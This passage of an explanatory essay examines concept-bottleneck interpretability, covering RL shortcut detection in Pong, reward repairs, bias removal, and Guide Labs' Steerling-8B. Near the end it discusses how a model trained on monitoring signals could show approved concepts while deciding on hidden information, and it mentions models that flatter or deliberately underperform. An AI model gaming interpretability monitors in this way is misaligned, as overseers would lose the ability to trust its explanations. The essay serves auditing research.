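| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than guessing for all four goals only with the video explanation. The video shows what an agent does in a situation, not how the network chooses its actions, so people may have succeeded just by watching the agent play. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

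The agent that tries to lose a life resembles an agent with a serious planted fault. Even with the video, people identified it in only 45 of 100 attempts, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. People said they understood the action descriptions almost as well as the videos, though they were right far less often with the descriptions, so their ratings were of little use for detecting such mistakes.

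In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) had much better results on a different task. They trained an agent to make coffee in a small game world by following a made-up recipe, then changed the world so that the agent failed. Seventy people watched videos of four of these failures. For each one, they tried to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it.

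The explanations came from a world model, a network that learns to predict how the agent's surroundings change after each action. Singh and colleagues trained a second network to work backwards, generating the scene that would have come before, given an action the agent should have taken and the result. About half of the participants saw these pictures next to the real scenes. They found the right answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for people who saw only the video and the real scenes. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per failure.

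This is a large effect, but the task suited the explanation well. The fault was a change in the world, which people could spot by comparing the two pictures. It is less clear whether the pictures would help someone find a fault inside a policy when nothing in the world has changed.

People did worst in the one case of the four that most resembles finding a shortcut. Singh and colleagues removed an object that the recipe didn't need, and the agent still went wrong, which suggests that it had come to depend on something irrelevant. Only 27% of people with the pictures worked out what had happened, compared with 3% of people without them.

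The pictures also raised people's trust in the agent (p ≈ 0.034), even though they had just watched it perform badly four times. Singh and colleagues had trained the agent to be brittle, so the extra trust was probably unjustified. People may have taken a helpful explanation as a sign that the agent was reliable.

### The comparison that would settle it

None of the human studies described here tests whether people find the same planted fault more often in a bottlenecked policy than in an ordinary one. The Blackjack study comes closest, because some players had a model with a known weakness. But all its models were concept bottlenecks, and the players were choosing moves, not looking for the cause of the model's errors.

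The apartment experiments suggest how to design part of such a study. Researchers could train a bottlenecked driving policy to brake for the wrong reason, then show every participant the same drives. One group would also see the concept values, another would see saliency maps, and a third would see nothing extra. Because the driving would be identical, any difference in how often the groups found the fault would come from the display. To test the bottleneck itself, researchers could add an ordinary policy with the same fault, but they would have to make sure the two policies drove equally well.

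A study would need much larger groups than the Blackjack study's 13 people each. If 50% of people find the fault without concepts and 65% find it with them, the study would need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

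## Finding a hidden shortcut and removing it

In a real audit nobody has planted the fault, so the auditor doesn't know what to look for. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-documented case of people finding such a fault by reading a concept-based policy. The researchers read one of the SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) they had built, mentioned earlier, and this led them to a previously unknown shortcut in Pong, although agents had been trained on Atari games for about a decade.

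### Objects, relations, then a tree

A SCoBot chooses its action in three steps, and a person can inspect the result of each one.

1. An object extractor lists what is on the screen, with each object's category, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. Fixed functions written by people turn this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
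3. A decision tree picks the action from the relations.

With ω for the extractor, μ for the relation functions, ρ for the tree and s for the last few frames, the policy is

a = ρ(μ(ω(s)))

For example, in one frame of a skiing game, the agent steers right because its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

A small neural network first learns the game, and VIPER then distils it into the tree. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, but the neural networks, which can compute distances themselves, did noticeably worse in only one.

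People can guide a SCoBot by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions before training. They can also write an extra reward as a weighted sum of relations, where gₖ is the value of relation k and αₖ is a weight that a person chooses:

R = Σₖ αₖ · gₖ

Delfosse and colleagues trained three copies of each agent on 20 million frames per game. These are the average scores:

| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided |
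|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

They conclude that SCoBots at least match pixel agents on all nine games and beat them on five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. The scores in the unguided column support this, but those in the guided column don't for Boxing, where guidance lowered the SCoBot's score by 28 points and left it well behind the pixel agent. The guided agents also had help that the pixel agents lacked, including extra rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing.

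Short training probably explains part of the lead. In the 2025 tests on simplified games, Delfosse and colleagues trained a pixel agent for ten times as many frames, and it scored 13,525 on the original Kangaroo. The table therefore supports the claim that the bottleneck did little harm at this training length better than the claim that it makes agents stronger.

### The wrong paddle

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. A sensible rule would compare the height of the agent's paddle with the ball's. When Delfosse and colleagues followed the unguided agent's tree through one frame, they found that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

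They explained this apparent absurdity by examining how the opponent moves. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The paddle is therefore almost as good a guide to the ball's height as the ball itself. It may even be more reliable, because the ball flickers on screen.

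The tree suggested that the agent would miss the ball if the opponent's paddle no longer indicated where the ball was. To test this, the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both SCoBots and the pixel agents. The pixel agents' importance maps had not revealed this reliance on the opponent's paddle, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

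The result for the pixel agents is perhaps the most useful. Nobody could read their networks, but they had trained on the same game, with the same near-perfect correlation, so reading one policy gave reason to suspect that all the others relied on that correlation too.

Hiding the opponent is a fairly blunt test, because the unfamiliar screen alone might make an agent fail. A second variant keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after it returns the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) explains how this variant was made. The source code of Atari games isn't public, so the researchers change the game's working memory while it runs. Their program compares the ball's position in successive steps, and whenever the ball is heading for the agent, it writes the opponent's old position back into memory. They had to work out which copy of that position to change, because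 the game stores it in two places and changing one of them has no effect.

Pong scores run from −21 to 21. In the HackAtari experiments, a pixel agent's score fell from 16.0 on the original game to −12.6 against the motionless opponent. People scored −13.7 on the original and −12.2 on the changed game, but this is weak evidence that the change didn't make the game harder. There may have been as few as three people, they lost badly in both versions, and the agent scored about the same as they did on the changed game. A pixel agent trained on the changed game is a better control. It scored 18.1, so the changed game is winnable, and the first agent failed because of what it had learned.

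Agents learn the shortcut to different degrees. In the 2025 tests, one trained with the IMPALA algorithm dropped only from 9 to 6.

### Three ways to repair it

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the SCoBot. The new agent scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play with the opponent hidden. It had learned to return steep shots that are hard for the opponent to catch.

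The retraining showed that an agent can play Pong well without seeing its opponent, which wasn't obvious beforehand. But hiding the opponent can't affect an agent that no longer receives the opponent's position, so we learn almost nothing about the repaired agent by repeating the test that exposed the fault.

The deletion also worked because Pong is simple. A policy that loses one cue often starts relying on a proxy for it, but with the opponent gone, the only moving objects left are the ball and the agent's own paddle.

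Kohler and colleagues repaired a similar fault without retraining. Their 2024 method turns a trained agent into a short Python program, and the program for Pong used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests. They replaced it with the ball's vertical position. The edited program did as well as before on the original game and no longer collapsed when the opponent stood still. This direct swap probably worked only because the two positions are nearly equal, so the rest of the test still made sense. Replacing "the brake lights ahead are on" with "the distance to the junction" would require at least a new threshold.

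The third repair changes the reward and leaves the inputs as they are. Delfosse and colleagues gave a SCoBot an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and report that the resulting agent didn't rely on the opponent. It also scored its first points sooner. An agent playing at random needs about 2,230 steps to score in Pong, while a novice agent with the extra reward made a winning shot about every 820 steps. This repair doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore the opponent, because the opponent's position is still among the inputs.

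### When the reward is at fault

Deleting an input would not have helped in Kangaroo. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. But punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points than climbing, so the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents learned to stay there and punch. They earned respectable scores but never completed the level.

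A policy like this has no shortcut in the usual sense, because it is doing what it is rewarded for. Delfosse and colleagues therefore added a reward for moving towards the joey, which meant going left or right depending on the floor, or going up for a smaller reward. The guided agents then completed the level every time. The researchers had also removed some concepts and several redundant actions, so the extra reward may not explain all of the improvement, but it is hard to see why an agent would have started climbing without it.

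A repaired reward can also have faults. In Skiing, the player gets a large reward at the end for the number of gates passed, which is too late for an agent to connect with its steering. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the two flags of the next gate, but the agent skied to the gate and stopped between the flags. They then added a reward for speed, and the final version scored −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player and −17,098 for random play.

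Kohler and colleagues handled a fault of this kind in Seaquest by editing the program. According to the instructions, the player should rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies and not each diver saved. They added one line at the top that sends the submarine up when a diver's position meets a certain condition. The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. An edit like this is easy to check because anyone can read it, but while the condition holds, it overrides every other rule in the program, including any that would avoid an enemy.

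### How much the bottleneck contributed

Hiding the opponent in Pong exposes the fault just as well in an ordinary pixel agent. The proof of the shortcut came from changing the game, not from the concept layer. The concept layer gave the researchers a reason to try that particular change and, afterwards, a named object to delete.

That is a real contribution, but the conditions were favourable. The auditors had designed the agent and knew what a sensible Pong player looks at. The researchers also simulated the human guidance by choosing for themselves which concepts to delete and which rewards to add. One success doesn't establish how often an outsider would notice a strange test in a tree, or how many odd-looking tests turn out to be harmless. A readable tree also doesn't guarantee that someone has found all its faults, since SCoBots still collapsed in two of the simplified games described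 earlier.

The object positions were also nearly perfect, because a program read them from the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse extractor by dropping 5% of the objects and adding random errors of about three pixels. With this noisier input, the neural versions of their agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

Real extractors can lower an agent's score more than that. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) used a network that learned to find objects without labels instead of the memory reader, and a set of if-then rules instead of the tree. In Pong, their best readable agent scored 14.4 with the learned extractor and 15.0 with perfect positions. In Boxing, the scores were 51.8 and 91.2. The extractor did worst in Skiing, where it labelled many trees as the player.

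In Pong, the learned extractor's main weakness was that it often failed to locate the ball. This could make an agent more likely to use the original shortcut, watching the opponent instead of the ball. An auditor of such an agent would have to find the shortcut and also check whether "opponent" in the tree refers to the actual opponent.

### Why deleting a bad concept is often not enough

Most tasks have more than one proxy for the same cue. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, studied repairs in this harder setting, using image classifiers. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can do well on it by looking at the background, but it then fails on a duck in a forest. The usual measure of this failure is worst-group accuracy, which is the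 accuracy on the combination of bird type and background that the classifier handles worst.

Deleting the background concepts can fail in two ways. Other concepts may carry some of the same information, or the classifier may have relied on the background so heavily that it has little else to use. In one model with text concepts, the most important concepts for "waterbird" included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After people deleted the concepts they considered spurious and the head was retrained on the same images, "water" replaced them. For "landbird", "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree".

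The training images cause this, so the method, CBDebug, changes them. It first uses the model's own encoder to score every training image on the deleted concepts, so the person who judged those few concepts doesn't have to label each image. It then weights each image so that the deleted concepts no longer predict the answer.

To compute the weights, CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the answers, which breaks any link between bird and background. A small classifier learns to tell real examples from shuffled ones. If η is its estimated probability that an example is from the shuffled set, the weight is

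u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose there are 100 images: 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 5 landbirds on water and 45 landbirds on land. After shuffling, we would expect 25 in each group. A waterbird on water then has η = 25/(25 + 45) and a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56. A waterbird on land has η = 25/(25 + 5) and a weight of 5. After weighting, each of the four groups counts as 25 images, so the background doesn't help predict the bird.

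Large weights make training unstable because a few unusual images dominate it. CBDebug therefore also alters images with low weights. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo at 25% strength into a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird".

Six computer science graduate students chose which concepts to delete, and in a second round the language model GPT-3.5 chose them. The table shows worst-group accuracy. "Patch concepts" are typical image fragments that the model found by itself. CelebA is a set of portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender.

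| | Waterbirds, patch concepts, people | Waterbirds, text concepts, people | Waterbirds, text concepts, GPT-3.5 | CelebA, text concepts, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 8.7% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 13.9% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 22.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 51.3% |

The largest gains were 26.1 percentage points with human feedback and 42.6 with automated feedback, but the repaired models with text concepts were still barely above 50% accuracy for their worst group. Guessing would give about 50% in every group because these tasks have two possible answers. On CelebA, average accuracy also fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The 7.5-point gain with patch concepts was smaller but produced a more useful classifier.

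The blending step didn't always help either. With text concepts, weights alone gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Results also varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation for the 51.9% figure was 16 points.

CBDebug's experiments test removing shortcuts much more than discovering them. The instructions told participants that the models had learned shortcuts and gave the example of a wolf classifier that relied on snow. Enouen and Galhotra also added potentially spurious concepts to the text list for participants to find. Even so, pairs of participants who judged the same text-based model agreed only 51% of the time on Waterbirds and 45% on pictures of cats and dogs. With patch concepts, agreement was 98% and 82%. An auditor's choice of what to delete may therefore depend a good deal on how the model presents its concepts.

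A policy that learns from recorded driving has a fixed dataset, so the same weights could apply to it, though Enouen and Galhotra tested only classifiers. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to reweight, so the closest equivalent is to change the environment during training, for example by making the opponent in Pong stand still in half of the games. This also helps when two cues almost never disagree, because a changed environment can produce as many frames where they disagree as training requires. Reweighting would have to put enormous weights on the few such frames in the dataset.

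### Gender without a gender concept

Sometimes the unwanted cue is a sensitive attribute such as gender. A concept layer looks like a safeguard, because a head that receives only "a stove" and "a kitchen" shouldn't be able to tell whether a man or a woman is cooking. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 20,800 photographs of people doing 200 different activities in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*.

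The researchers measured how well one can guess a person's gender from the model's answer alone. Some of this predictability is unavoidable, because the photographs show men and women doing different things. To correct for that, they randomly corrupted the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model, measured how well one can guess gender from those labels, and subtracted the result. The remainder, called bias amplification, is the predictability that the model adds.

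| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.1% | 8.7 points |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.5% | 8.2 points |
| Ordinary network, debiased | 42.8% | 7.2 points |
| Bottleneck with filter, debiased | 42.7% | 6.3 points |

The bottleneck alone reduced bias by only half a point. Its 1,976 concepts came from a language model, and most had nothing to do with gender. Tong and colleagues then removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated as most biased and retrained the head. This did not reduce bias. They suspect the retrained head drew the same information from other concepts. Setting the removed concepts to zero without retraining did reduce bias, but only by 0.3 points.

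Choosing which concepts to remove isn't easy. When the researchers trained the same kind of model to predict gender, it relied on "a necktie" and "a blouse", as expected, but also on "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". Someone checking the list for stereotypes would probably have kept the last three.

For one photograph of a person frying food, the concepts that contributed most to the correct answer were sensible ones, including a stove, a kitchen and an oven. But 332 concepts contributed something, and the 307 smallest contributions together mattered about as much as the top eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest, the answer changed from "frying" to "cooking". An auditor who read only those 25 would therefore have missed concepts that the original answer depended on.

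The best result, a 28% cut in bias amplification compared with the ordinary network, came from combining a filter with debiasing. The filter kept only the strongest concept values for each image and set the rest to zero. Debiasing trained a second network to predict gender from the model's answers and penalised the model when the predictions were right. Debiasing alone gave the ordinary network more than half of that improvement, so the concept layer helped but was not essential. Debiasing also needs gender labels for the training images, so it only works against an attribute that somebody has already identified.

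### An order of work

These cases support a six-step sequence, illustrated below for a driving policy that may be relying on the brake lights of the car ahead.

1. Read the whole rule, including the small weights and rarely used branches. The auditor notices that the tree tests "the brake lights ahead are on" before it tests "the light is red".
2. Turn the suspicion into a prediction that could fail, such as "with no car ahead, this policy will drive through a red light".
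3. Change the environment to match, here with a simulated red light on an empty road. If the policy fails, train another one on the changed version to check that the task is still possible.
4. Edit whatever caused the fault. This may be an input, a line of the rule or, as in Kangaroo, the reward.
5. Retrain on data in which the cue and the right action come apart, then read the new rule for substitutes. "The gap ahead is shrinking" would be an obvious one.
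6. Test again, using a change that the repaired policy can still perceive. For example, have the car ahead drive through the red light and see whether the policy follows it.

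## Concept layers in large language models

All of these repairs depended on someone being able to list what the task requires, and for Pong that list is short. A large language model is also a policy, since it takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. No short list covers what its task requires, because the right token may depend on French grammar, the rules of chess or the name of a character who last appeared twenty pages earlier.

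Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* with a design called CB-LLM. Its concepts belong to narrow tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that for news articles, they are categories such as world, sport, business and technology news. Four such categories carry at most two bits of information about an article, whereas picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take almost 17. CB-LLM therefore has an unsupervised path alongside the concepts to carry whatever else the model needs to write a sentence.

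Adversarial training is used to keep the concepts out of the side path. A second network is trained to predict the concepts from the path's contents, and the path is adjusted until those predictions fail. Without this step, an auditor could switch "sport" to "business" and the model might keep writing about football, because the side path still held the old topic. As with the side channels described earlier, the path can still carry undeclared reasons. A stronger network might also recover concepts that the one used in training missed.

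### Inside Steerling-8B

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It uses 33,732 labelled concepts instead of a handful of topics. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to human-readable concepts and to the training data. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how it works.

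Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters in 32 layers. Most language models write one token after another, but this one learned by filling in hidden tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64. For each position, the layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model would send h straight to its output head, which gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the last layer and the output head, which rewrites h as a sum:

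h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the labelled concepts. Each has its own vector, which the module multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, û, works the same way for 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual, ε, is h − k̂ − û.

The output head only multiplies and adds, so the logit of a token y splits in the same way, with W_y as the head's weights for that token:

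logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the model is completing "The driver stopped because the light was" and gives "red" a logit of 9. The labelled concept "traffic signals" might contribute 2.4, the labelled concept "road safety" 0.6, the discovered concepts a total of 5.0, and the residual 1.0. Removing "traffic signals" while leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logit by exactly 2.4.

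To explain why the model wrote "red", an auditor has to compare a concept's contributions to the rival answers. If "traffic signals" adds 2.4 to the logits of both "red" and "green", it has no effect on the choice between them.

The residual ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to h, and the output head receives exactly what it would in an ordinary model. The module splits h into parts but excludes nothing, so it is not a bottleneck in the sense used so far. The parts would still add up to h if the concept vectors were random, because the residual would make up the difference. For the same reason, an edit to a concept works only if the residual keeps its old value. Recalculating the residual would cancel the edit.

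Training therefore determines whether the items mean anything. One loss trains the module to detect the labelled concepts. Another trains the discovered concepts to account for whatever the labelled ones miss, and a third penalises overlap between the two groups. Training also randomly drops part of the residual so the model can't rely on it too heavily. Guide Labs tried removing the residual altogether, but kept it because the model was less capable without it, as described earlier.

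### Where 33,732 labels come from

No team of people could label a trillion tokens, so Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas to do it.

1. A language model, Mistral Small, read 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents and gave each one free-form tags, about 500 million in total.
2. Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones.
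3. Mistral Small named the remaining clusters, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.
4. A much smaller model learned to assign these concepts to passages, then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

The small model's labels fit their passages less well than the original tags did, averaging 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.62 for the tags. Mistral Small was again the judge. People rated only small samples, and gave scores about 0.4 points higher. A mistake that Mistral Small makes consistently could pass through tagging, naming and judging unnoticed.

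Guide Labs tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words, each made up of words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept. They found a recognisable concept behind 55% of the lists and judged 17% incoherent or noisy. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts.

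This is good evidence that most of the names make sense. But the annotators saw words from the corpus and nothing from inside Steerling-8B, so the study can't show that the model's "traffic signals" value represents traffic signals.

Most of the concepts also describe what a passage is about. About 33,600 are subjects, roughly 80 are tones of voice, 38 are references to demographic groups, and eight concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The subject of a passage rarely explains why a model gave a particular answer. When a model does a sum, for example, "arithmetic" will be active whether the answer is right or wrong.

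The labels are loose about position too. They apply to a whole passage, so training combines the activations kₜ of a concept at all the hidden tokens t in the passage:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

Activations of only 0.03 at each of 100 hidden tokens combine to give a concept score of 95%, so the model can get full credit for detecting a concept without identifying any word that expresses it.

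### How much of a prediction has a name

To measure how much of each prediction goes through the concept module, Guide Labs compares the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring their signs:

share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average was 87.6% after the main training and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions, which leaves 12.4% and 10.7% for the residual. In the traffic-light example, the share not from the residual is 8/9, or about 89%.

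This figure counts labelled and discovered concepts together, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives no separate share for each. In the example, the labelled concepts supply a third of the total, but the combined share would be the same if they supplied 0.1 and the discovered concepts 7.9. So 89% is not the share of the prediction that comes from concepts named in advance. Discovered concepts get their names after training, much as in other methods that interpret finished models. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, they tend to score lower on coherence than the labelled ones, around 0.20 to 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45, though the two groups overlap considerably.

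Ignoring the signs can also hide a large residual. If the labelled concepts contribute +5, the discovered ones −4 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 90%, but the final logit is 2 and the residual accounts for half of it.

To keep the list short, the finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts per token (a word or part of a word), which is still up to 160 in total. In the scene-classification study, people already recognised concepts less reliably when the list grew from 8 to 16.

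### The cost in ability

Guide Labs trained language models of several sizes with and without the concept module, then measured how quickly their prediction error, or loss, fell as computing power grew. For models that write one token at a time, doubling the computation lowered the loss by about 4.1% without the module and 4.7% with it. For models that fill in hidden tokens, like Steerling-8B, the reductions were 3.6% without the module and 4.9% with it.

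So the module did not slow improvement, and it probably didn't speed it up either. The smallest models with a module started at a disadvantage that shrank as the models grew, which made their improvement look faster. Once added to a network of 10 million parameters, the concept module makes up about 89% of the total, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B.

The table compares Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, before and after training to follow instructions. The computation figures from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* are approximate and relative to Steerling-8B. The two average scores cover different sets of tests.

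| Model | Training computation | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs says that before instruction training, Steerling-8B is within about 10% of the other models on average, which is roughly right. After instruction training, it is about 26% below their average. It trails LLaDA by a wide margin at both stages. LLaDA is the most similar of these models because it also fills in hidden tokens, but it used about twice the computation.

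These comparisons don't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. The other models learned from different data, and Guide Labs found that its corpus contained too little mathematics and code. A schedule that hid too many tokens late in training also damaged the model's general knowledge, and later training only partly corrected these problems. Measuring the module's effect directly would require training the same 8-billion-parameter network on the same data without it.

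### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims that interpretability improves as models grow. The claim rests on four measures: how well the module detects the labelled concepts, how separate the labelled and discovered parts are, how much of the prediction goes through concepts, and how well the tokens most strongly associated with each concept match its name. All four improved with more computation. Detection and separation depended mainly on model size, and the match with names depended mainly on the amount of data.

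Guide Labs refers to three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets it lists for the models with concept modules span a 31-fold range, from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more computation than the largest of these budgets, so it is a useful test of whether the trends continue. The table shows two predictions for it, one based on total computation and the other on model size and data separately.

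| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share through concepts | 91.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Match with names, 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs reports that overlap came out better than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction from computation alone. Overlap was about two and a half times what the other method predicted, and that method fitted the smaller models better. Overlap then rose to 2.86 after instruction training, so a trend across model sizes doesn't guarantee that overlap will stay low through the next stage of training.

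The published detection error of 0.002 is weak evidence that the module recognises much, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. In Guide Labs' test of its labelling model, a passage had about eight labels out of 33,732. A model that gave every concept the same small probability, without reading the passage, would have an error of about 0.0023.

Three of the four measures also track things that the training rewards directly. Larger models usually get better at whatever they are trained to do, so improvement on these three was expected. The match with names is more informative because the losses used in the scaling experiments didn't target it. However, Mistral Small both wrote the names and scored the match.

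Earlier results from the same company were less favourable. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) compared three sizes of model and found that concept detection stayed flat, as did a measure of how sharply each concept focuses on particular tokens. Only the separation between the two parts improved. Both publications compare models with concept modules to one another, and neither measures what people can do with them. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the module keeps working as the model grows better than it supports the claim that larger models are easier to understand.

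### An exact sum and a faithful name

Steerling-8B's arithmetic makes it possible to calculate each concept's contribution to an output exactly. That calculation doesn't establish that the concept's name describes what the model was computing, which requires separate evidence.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* itself draws this distinction, using the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The calculated effect of "sports" on the output would be correct, but the name would not fully describe the concept. This is another case of leakage, and the penalty on overlap doesn't rule it out, because it compares the labelled concepts with the discovered ones and measures only linear relationships. For example, if a labelled value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and a discovered value is its square, the two have no linear relationship, although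 the labelled value completely determines the discovered one.

The module's position creates a further difficulty. In the driving examples, the encoder detects a red light before the head outputs the braking action. In Steerling-8B, the module extracts concepts only after all 32 layers have run. If those layers have already determined that the next word will be "guilty", a concept such as "criminal verdicts" may be active because of that word. The display would then accurately show the active concepts, but not the reason the model produced the word.

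Guide Labs' own steering tests suggest that the earlier layers didn't always use the module's concepts. Engineers added a concept's vector to the later layers and checked whether the text moved towards that concept. Before special training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the engineers added them. If the earlier layers had represented those concepts in the same way as the module, adding the vectors should have worked.

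Guide Labs fixed this by training the model to activate a concept whenever its vector was added, and to write words that express it. Steering's combined score for concept and writing quality rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version. This training makes the controls work better, but it can't show that the model had been using those vectors in its own reasoning.

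Another experiment shows how easily a concept's values can stop matching its name. When training a smaller model, Guide Labs replaced the predicted concept values with the labels about half of the time, and the match between concepts and names scored about 3.7 out of 5. When Guide Labs phased out the replacement completely, the score stalled near 2.6, while the model's ability stayed the same.

A forum post from soon after the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises a related objection. It calls the method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to monitor it. The worry is that the model learns to produce readable labels while its decisions depend on something else.

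The concepts feed directly into the output, and removing one changes the logits by a known amount, which answers the post's suggestion that they might have no causal effect on the model's decisions. In an online discussion of the release, adebayoj, speaking for the developers, similarly told another critic that the link between concepts and output is a constraint built into the architecture and the training. That reply covers the last step, but not whether the 32 layers before it reached their result in the way the labels suggest.

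The danger is probably modest as long as training rewards only accurate descriptions of a passage, because hiding the passage's subject would not increase the reward. The danger would grow if developers followed one of the technical report's suggestions for future work and rewarded a model based on which concepts it uses to make decisions. The model could then get the reward by activating approved concepts while basing its decisions on information in the discovered part or the residual.

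One response is to put bottlenecks earlier in the network. ParityTransformer (July 2026) puts them in every layer, but only at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This lets an auditor inspect bottlenecks before the final step, but every layer then needs its own test for leakage.

### Bad outputs, and agents

In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that all the published examples seemed to be good outputs and asked to see a bad one explained. Guide Labs later published *Alignment Without Retraining* in March 2026. In one of its examples, a prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. An auditor looks up which concepts drove the text, then suppresses them while the model runs.

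Subtracting a concept's vector to suppress it lowers the logits of words the concept makes more likely, but also raises the logits of words it makes less likely. When Guide Labs subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The final method therefore lowers only the logits of words the concept makes more likely.

Explosives are a favourable case for this kind of audit because the subject of the text makes it harmful. adebayoj also says the model can reveal why it is flattering a user or deliberately underperforming. That would be much harder to show with concepts that mostly name subjects, since a flattering answer and an honest one can be about the same subject.

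The link to training data is also weaker than the word "trace" implies, because the system only searches for passages that resemble the output. The technical report does not claim that these passages caused the output, so an auditor can use them as leads but not as proof of where a fault came from.

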